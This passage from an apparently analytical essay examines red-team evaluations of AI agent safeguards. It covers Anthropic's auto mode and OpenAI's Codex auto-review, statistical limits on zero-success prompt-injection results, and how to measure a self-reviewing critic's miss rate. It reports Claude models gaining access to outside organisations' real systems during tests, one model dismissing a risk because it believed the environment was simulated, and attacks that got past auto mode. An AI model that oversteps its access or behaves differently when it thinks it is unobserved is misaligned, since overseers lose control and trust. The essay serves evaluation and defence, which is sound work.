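The zero is weaker evidence for auto mode than it appears. If the average of 0.09% covers the same three models with 720 attempts each, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks left to prevent, and the result mainly reflects the models' own resistance to these attacks.

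The Codex figures are more informative about the value of a check, because many attacks succeeded without one. In auto-review mode, 69% fewer attacks succeeded than with full access. Some of that reduction may be due to the sandbox rather than the reviewer, because full access removes both.

Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser through its own software and didn't test the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. It developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that doesn't appear in the results, and didn't adapt them to each system. An attacker who could practise on the actual target would probably do better. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results, and that version might perform differently. Every scenario involved prompt injection, so the exercise provides no evidence about overeager actions or honest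 mistakes.

Even if none of the 720 attempts succeeded, attacks of the same kind could still succeed. If the attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But ten runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way. If the repeats added no information, the effective sample would be only 72 scenarios, and the limit would be about 4%.

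Both limits apply to a single attempt by an attacker who chooses at random from similar scenarios, but real attackers can try again. In benchmark figures given in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time in one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. Repetition therefore raised the risk tenfold, though independent attempts would have raised it further, to about 3.0%.

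Real attackers can also try attacks that aren't in the sample. About three weeks after Anthropic published the zero result, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack that got past auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) points out that this attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios, so both results can be true. Rehberger cautioned that his few runs don't establish a general success rate.

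### Where red-teaming falls short

Adding scenarios reduces the sampling problem but doesn't make the setting realistic. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more as testing moves from a model to a system to several agents. The outcome of a coding agent's test, for example, can depend on the files, tools and permissions the testers give it.

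Artificial settings can make a system look worse as well as better. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations during tests. Anthropic later judged this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also noted that the tests lacked safeguards its products have, including auto mode.

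A model may also behave differently because it believes it is being tested. According to InfoQ (2026), the model in one of those incidents recognised that a step would be improper, then dismissed the risk because it had wrongly concluded that the environment was simulated. Here the belief made the model less careful, but a model that expected to be graded might be more careful than usual. Either effect would make a red team's results a poor guide to everyday behaviour.

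The incident also shows how a self-test without a probe can fail. The model raised a sound objection, then answered it based on a false belief.

Developer funding is a reason for caution with both exercises. Anthropic paid for Trajectory Labs' work and published its results. The figures from Apollo's trial also come from Anthropic, since Apollo's own account contains none. Apollo sells a monitoring product for agents and invites other developers to have their monitors red-teamed, so it has reasons both to find faults and to stay on good terms with possible customers. The numbers may still be accurate, and Anthropic did publish an unflattering 12%, but readers can't see whether a company chose not to publish other exercises.

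The most basic limit of independent red-teaming is that the red team is absent when the agent acts. Its findings protect the user only if the developer has already used them to improve the critic, add a fixed check or tighten the agent's permissions.

### Measuring the self-test

A self-test's records can't show how reliable it is, because they don't show what share of dangerous actions it missed. Suppose the test reviews 200 high-risk actions and correctly blocks eight. If ten of the 200 were dangerous, it missed 20% of them, but if 80 were, it missed 90%. The log would look the same in both cases, since it records every missed action as an approval.

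Having the agent review its approvals again wouldn't solve this. If 30% of dangerous actions escape every round, as in the earlier calculation, three rounds let through about 302 of every 1,000. A fourth round by the same critic would flag only about two of those 302. A developer who relied on that audit would conclude that the self-test misses almost nothing.

A red team can measure the miss rate because it knows which actions are dangerous before the critic judges them. It can stage deletions of shared data in a copy of the real environment and count how many the critic approves. If it mixes in harmless deletions, it can also measure the false-alarm rate. If it records the round in which each block occurs, it can count the dangerous actions that the first round approved but a second or third round blocked, which the experiments with blocking critics did not measure.

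Apollo's method of injecting prepared actions into recorded sessions works for testing a separate reviewer, but in a same-conversation check, injected actions could hide much of the self-attribution bias. The tests therefore have to be on-policy, which means the team must create situations that tempt the agent to propose the dangerous action itself. This is slow because agents may resist the temptation in most runs.

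To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the team would also need about 300 independent dangerous actions with no misses. Anthropic's set of real overeager actions contained 52. Even a sample of 300 would support the claim only for the kinds of action it represents.

A self-test's miss rate also has to be measured more often than a separate reviewer's. Apollo expects to run its campaigns when a new version of a monitor appears or when the risk from new models rises, and developers can update a monitor without changing the agent. In a self-test, the agent and the critic are the same model, so every new release changes both and the old miss rate no longer applies.
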